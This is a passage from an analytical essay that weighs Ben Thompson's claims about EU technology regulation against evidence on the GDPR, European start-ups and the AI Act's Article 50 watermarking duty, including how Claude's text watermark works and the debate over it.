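Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tested something close to the first prediction in *Privacy & market concentration* (2022). They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. Each time, they recorded which outside suppliers the site used for advertising, audience measurement, hosting and other services. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000.

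| Change from before the GDPR | After one week | After 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Advertising suppliers per website | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration, all suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The first week went much as Thompson expected. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. But most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, and even in advertising the index had risen only from 345 to 367, which is still very low. The long-run figures are less reliable, because websites were already using more of these suppliers before the law and there was no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. The index also counts websites, not money, so it cannot show whether Google raised its prices.

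Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose whether or not a website asked for consent, which does not quite fit Thompson's explanation that small networks would fail because they could not obtain users' consent. Websites chose to keep the bigger suppliers, perhaps because those suppliers offered better products or seemed legally safer. Websites with a small share of European visitors also dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. The researchers suspect that this is because the GDPR's fines are calculated on global revenue, which supports Thompson's later argument about such fines.

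Weak enforcement may explain why the effect faded. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites for 18 months and found losses that grew with time and enforcement. Weekly visits were down by 4.9% after three months and by 10% after 18. The smallest websites were among the worst affected, which fits Thompson's claim, although nearly a quarter of the websites gained visitors. By contrast, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on which companies tracked users of British Android apps. The tracking market was highly concentrated, but some small specialised trackers had won fairly high shares.

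### The GDPR and new apps

The most dramatic support for Thompson's claim about newcomers comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimate that consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

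Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself in its first big clear-out of outdated and low-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day at the end of March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total number of apps in its store stayed about the same between the first and second quarters of that year.

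The reply is persuasive about the apps that vanished. Janßen and colleagues admit that they have no control group, and their own comparison supports the reply. In the following year, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of those from six distant countries, including Japan and India. Either the GDPR drove out apps everywhere or something else did. One in seven of the 650 German developers they surveyed had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. That effect is real, but it probably could not account for the loss of a third of the store's apps.

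The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's clear-out, because it also happened in Apple's store. One in eleven of the German developers said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. But the number of new apps had been falling since mid-2017, possibly because developers were preparing for the law or because the app boom was ending. The GDPR probably discouraged some newcomers, but the 47% is best treated as an upper limit on its effect.

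These results support Thompson's view that regulation weighs more heavily on small companies, but not his view about timing. Budd (2026) points out that Google, Meta and Amazon were already big enough to absorb the cost of the GDPR when it arrived, and argues that a rule introduced late can protect the companies it was meant to discipline. If so, waiting until after the invention, as Thompson recommends, does not solve the problem, because by the time the harm is clear there may already be incumbents for the rule to protect.

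### Why Europe fell behind

Thompson's critics and supporters disagree about how much regulation explains why Europe has few large technology companies. Both sides draw on *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission in September 2024. Draghi counted about 100 technology-focused EU laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and said the burden was especially heavy for young companies. ICLE, an American think tank, reads the report as linking overregulation to European start-ups' difficulty in growing.

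Draghi also blamed a lack of risk capital and a single market still divided along national lines. He reported that 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 later moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. This number is weak evidence against EU regulation, though it is often quoted as such. A company may move to be near investors or customers, and a headquarters in California does not free it from the GDPR if it still serves Europeans.

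Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that four other causes matter more than regulation. European companies have to deal with many languages and national legal systems to reach a market as large as the American one. They find it harder to raise money because Europe's capital markets are small and fragmented. Harsh bankruptcy laws and a fear of failure discourage founders from taking risks. The United States has also been much better at attracting talented immigrants.

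The timing supports Bradford's argument. Google and Facebook became giants long before the GDPR, the DMA or the AI Act, so these laws cannot have caused Europe's original failure to produce a rival. They could still make it harder for Europe to catch up, and one of the causes Bradford gives is itself partly regulatory, since 27 national authorities may interpret the same law differently. Meta's complaint in 2024 was largely about this kind of uncertainty over interpretation.

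### New entrants in Europe

OpenAI encountered regulatory obstacles in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took the service offline there. Chau, in *The Costs of Europe's GDPR Regime*, compares Italy to China and North Korea for this. The comparison does not account for ChatGPT's return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

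Anthropic was slower to enter the EU, opening its chatbot, Claude, to consumers there in May 2024, ten months after the United States and Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in Europe before Thompson wrote that it was becoming foolish for newer companies to enter, so their presence does not strictly refute a prediction about later arrivals. But they were young companies with small European businesses, and could have left without losing much business. Instead they opened more offices, including in Paris and Munich. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, which gives Google a serious competitor in its main business. According to Thompson's summary, Anthropic chose in August 2026 to add a watermark to Claude's text because of the AI Act, although he thinks this is a terrible idea.

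Mistral is a harder case for Thompson, because it started in Europe. Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, five years after the GDPR took effect and while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In his 2024 essay Thompson wrote that the EU "doesn't build anything pertinent to technology", then acknowledged Mistral's "compelling" models in a footnote and warned that the French case against Nvidia could be fatal to Mistral. Mistral was still operating in September 2025, when investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, valued it at €11.7 billion, far less than OpenAI's valuation.

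All three companies had raised enough money to pay for lawyers. Thompson's prediction may hold better for a start-up with ten employees, which would feel the cost of compliance much more. Nobody has a good count of the start-ups that stay out of Europe, because they seldom announce it.

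## The AI Act and the watermarking of Claude's text

Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, expected the AI Act to help companies like Mistral. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, he called it "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers". Thompson replied in his July 2024 Stratechery essay that a launchpad without a rocket is "just a burned out piece of concrete". He argued that "you can only regulate what is built" and that Europe builds nothing that matters in technology, though he made an exception for Mistral in a footnote.

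Taken literally, Thompson's reply to Breton is wrong, because the AI Act covers anyone who offers AI in the EU, wherever they built it. Thompson knew that the EU regulates American companies, but he expected this power to fade as European rules raised the cost of serving the region. He was therefore predicting that the EU would run short of things to regulate, because it had few AI companies of its own and would deter foreign ones.

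### The delays to the Act

The EU has since postponed much of the Act. According to datenrecht.ch (2026), a Swiss site on data law, the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, the latest dates the Commission had proposed.

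The main reason, according to the law firm Cooley, was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were overdue. The Commission also presented the package as a simplification of its digital rules, Euronews (2025) reported, but datenrecht.ch considers the relief beyond the delays smaller than expected. The amendments even added two bans. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists them as AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

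The delay gives some support to Thompson's objection to early rules. The EU set a deadline before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet it, and then had to move it. But the EU kept the duties, and Thompson argues that the duties themselves keep companies away, which is a different problem from late standards.

### Article 50(2) and the code of practice

The duty to mark AI-generated content hardly moved, and it is the one AI Act duty on which Thompson is known to have written at length. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can detect it as artificial. The Commission aims to reduce deception and manipulation. Edwards (2026) notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that the marking has to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for its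 cost, and that providers need not mark text when the AI only helps with standard editing.

Article 50(4) requires publishers and other users of AI to visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes the odd result that a website can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label, while Claude may leave a hidden mark in an email it only proofread.

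A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. The Commission judged it adequate on 8 July, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign can rely on the code in every member state, whereas the rest must individually satisfy national authorities that their own methods are good enough. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), cites one of Thompson's paid updates as saying that the code applies to text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, that providers must forbid their users to remove the mark, and that the mark should survive ordinary handling, such as copying and scanning.

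About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models. About half of the July signatories were small or young companies. The list includes European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, but only 103 of the 266 signed the section for providers, and many of the others are advertising agencies and news sites that use AI made by someone else. The list is therefore poor evidence that Europe builds more AI than Thompson thought.

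New AI systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July (DLA Piper, 2026), less than two weeks before the first deadline. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### How Claude's watermark works

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It estimates how likely every candidate is to come next, and a random number then determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could reasonably continue with "overcast" or "grey".

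The watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. Suppose Claude would choose "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that the watermark doesn't change those proportions. The preceding words keep changing, so the calculated numbers look as random as ordinary ones. But software that has the key can repeat the calculation for a finished text and check how well the words fit the calculated numbers.

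Detecting the watermark takes many word choices, because a human writer might have picked any single word too. Suppose the key favours a different half of the candidate words at each point, and watermarked text contains a favoured word 60% of the time, compared with 50% for other text. In a passage with 100 such choices, other text would reach 60 favoured words by chance about 3% of the time. With 400 choices, it would reach 240 less than once in 20,000 passages. The watermark is therefore harder to detect in short texts. It is also harder to detect in factual passages and computer code, where often only one word is right.

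A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or who the user was. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, because the text may be too short or may come from another company's model with a different key. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if all the ideas are the user's, because Claude chooses every word.

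Few people can check for the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that need it to comply with the Act. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

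### The effect on quality

Most of the public argument in August was about whether watermarking makes Claude write worse. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Google had tested it on its chatbot, Gemini, by comparing user ratings of about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not. The share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

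Gruber considers the thumbs data worthless, because nobody gives a chatbot a thumbs-down for choosing the second-best word. He is right that the measure is crude. It could show that users had become less satisfied, but it would probably miss a slight loss of precision. Tsai (2026), in *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content*, adds that Google tested Gemini, not Claude, in 2024, and that models have changed a great deal since. Anthropic says it found no effect on Claude's writing in its own tests, but gives no figures.

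The better evidence is the method itself. The watermark may push the model away from the best word in any one sentence, as Gruber's first article assumed, but an ordinary random number does so equally often. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson compares a model's possible answers to a cloud of roughly equally good texts, from which every user has always received one at random. In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (Daring Fireball, 2026), Gruber allowed that the watermark might leave quality unchanged, though he doubted it. *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* reports a small informal test by Goedecke, in which visitors to a website could not pick the watermarked answer out of three.

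Watermarking has one small known drawback. With the settings Google used, answers to the same question vary a little less, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a commenter quotes on Tsai's site. Anthropic has not said exactly which settings it chose.

### Thompson's objection

Thompson wrote about the watermark for subscribers on 12 August, two days before Anthropic explained the method, in a post whose title included the words "How It (Probably) Works". He calls the watermark "a terrible idea, first and foremost for philosophical reasons" in *EU*, his public list of posts on the subject, but the reasons are behind the paywall. In their free weekly summary, Thompson and Sharp say only that they returned to the matter on their podcast, Sharp Tech, and discussed how ideas have spread over the centuries. Sharp also expects his son to feel differently about AI-generated output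 than he does. This is only a hint that Thompson doubts whether the origin of an idea should matter.

If his objection is mainly philosophical, even a perfect quality test would not settle it. The developer James Padolsey makes such an objection, which Gruber quotes. Padolsey argues that nobody distrusts a sum because a calculator produced it, or marks a text because a spellchecker corrected it. He sees no principle in treating a tool as suspect only once it can write a whole sentence, and calls this "a moral premium placed on difficulty itself".

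The comparison works for some kinds of writing. Someone who reads a manual wants correct instructions and has little reason to care who wrote them. But a teacher reads an essay to find out what the student understands, and people read a letter of condolence partly because someone took the trouble to write it. In these cases, a reader who doesn't know AI was used has been misled about something that matters. Aaronson says his academic colleagues have been begging him for a way to detect cheating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that giving people more information is generally good, and that they can decide for themselves how to react.

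Gruber also finds it offensive that anything except his own needs should influence text written for him, and Claude watermarks even private conversations that nobody else will ever read. Mowshowitz replies that companies already make thousands of decisions about a model for reasons other than the customer's wishes, including legal requirements and preventing harm. That is true, and the watermark is one of the milder examples because it has no noticeable downside for the user.

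The mark can still harm people who have deceived nobody. A scientist who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it gets the same mark as someone who had Claude invent the paper. Edwards, a law professor who thinks Anthropic is making a good-faith effort to comply, says the mark is meant only to alert readers that AI may have been involved. If people treat it as proof of authorship, she blames social norms, not Anthropic. But she expects unscrupulous users to evade such marks while ordinary people go along with them, and she worries that online platforms will start to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that content is deceptive. A university that punished students because of the mark alone would also be wrongly treating it as evidence of deception.

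By the standard of Thompson's 2024 essay, the watermarking rule belongs with the cookie pop-ups, which he dislikes but accepts the EU has the right to impose. It isn't what he called theft, because Anthropic can still charge what it likes for Claude and need not share it with rivals. Lawmakers also didn't force companies to invent something, since Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years when the duty took effect.

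### One watermark for the whole world

Anthropic applies Claude's watermark everywhere because, it says, "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Americans who use Claude therefore get text marked to satisfy a European law. This is an example of the Brussels effect, and Thompson gave reasons in his 2024 essay to expect less of it. California's law on marking AI content is unlikely to be the reason for the watermark because, according to Aaronson, it exempts text.

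Gruber finds the explanation hard to believe from a company that was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. He suspects that Anthropic and Google really want to recognise their own models' text to avoid training future models on it. Google started watermarking without a legal duty to do so, so companies may well have their own reasons. But Anthropic began only when the Act required it, and Gruber offers no evidence for his theory.

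It is also unclear whether the law allows a watermark for Europeans only. Goedecke, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, reads the Act as covering any service offered in the EU, including what it produces for users elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, asked why Anthropic could not mark text for EU users alone, and a reader pointed him to Article 2, which sets out whom the Act covers. If Goedecke's reading is right, the Act itself would require the worldwide watermark, which would then be weaker evidence about the cost of running two versions.

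OpenAI evidently reads the law differently. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU, and let developers who build on its models opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) also describes the change as one for the EU. If OpenAI can separate its European users, Anthropic probably could too, given enough time and effort.

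Aaronson and a colleague, Hendrik Kirchner, had a working watermark at OpenAI years earlier, but Aaronson says the company's leaders feared that customers would leave for a rival without one. Search Engine Journal reports that in a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark. A law that binds every provider removes most of this fear inside the EU, which is why Aaronson wrote "Thanks, EU!" Outside the EU, a rival without a watermark could still win those customers, which probably explains why OpenAI limited its watermarking to the EU.

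The choices of Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that Thompson was right that cost decides whether companies apply European rules worldwide, but too confident about the consequences. Watermarking adds almost nothing to a company's costs, unlike opening the iPhone to rivals, so Anthropic had little reason to offer a separate version of Claude in Europe. OpenAI probably stood to lose customers, and it chose a European version of ChatGPT. Both companies still chose to comply in Europe rather than withhold their products there.

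Mowshowitz, who likes the watermark, expects a similar limit. He predicts that if the EU tried to censor what AI models say, American companies would refuse to apply the rules worldwide and threaten to cut Europe off. According to Anthropic's support page, which covers models released as late as November 2026, the watermark still applies worldwide and now includes models as old as Claude Opus 3. But Anthropic said in August that it was still evaluating other approaches, so it may eventually drop the watermark outside Europe.
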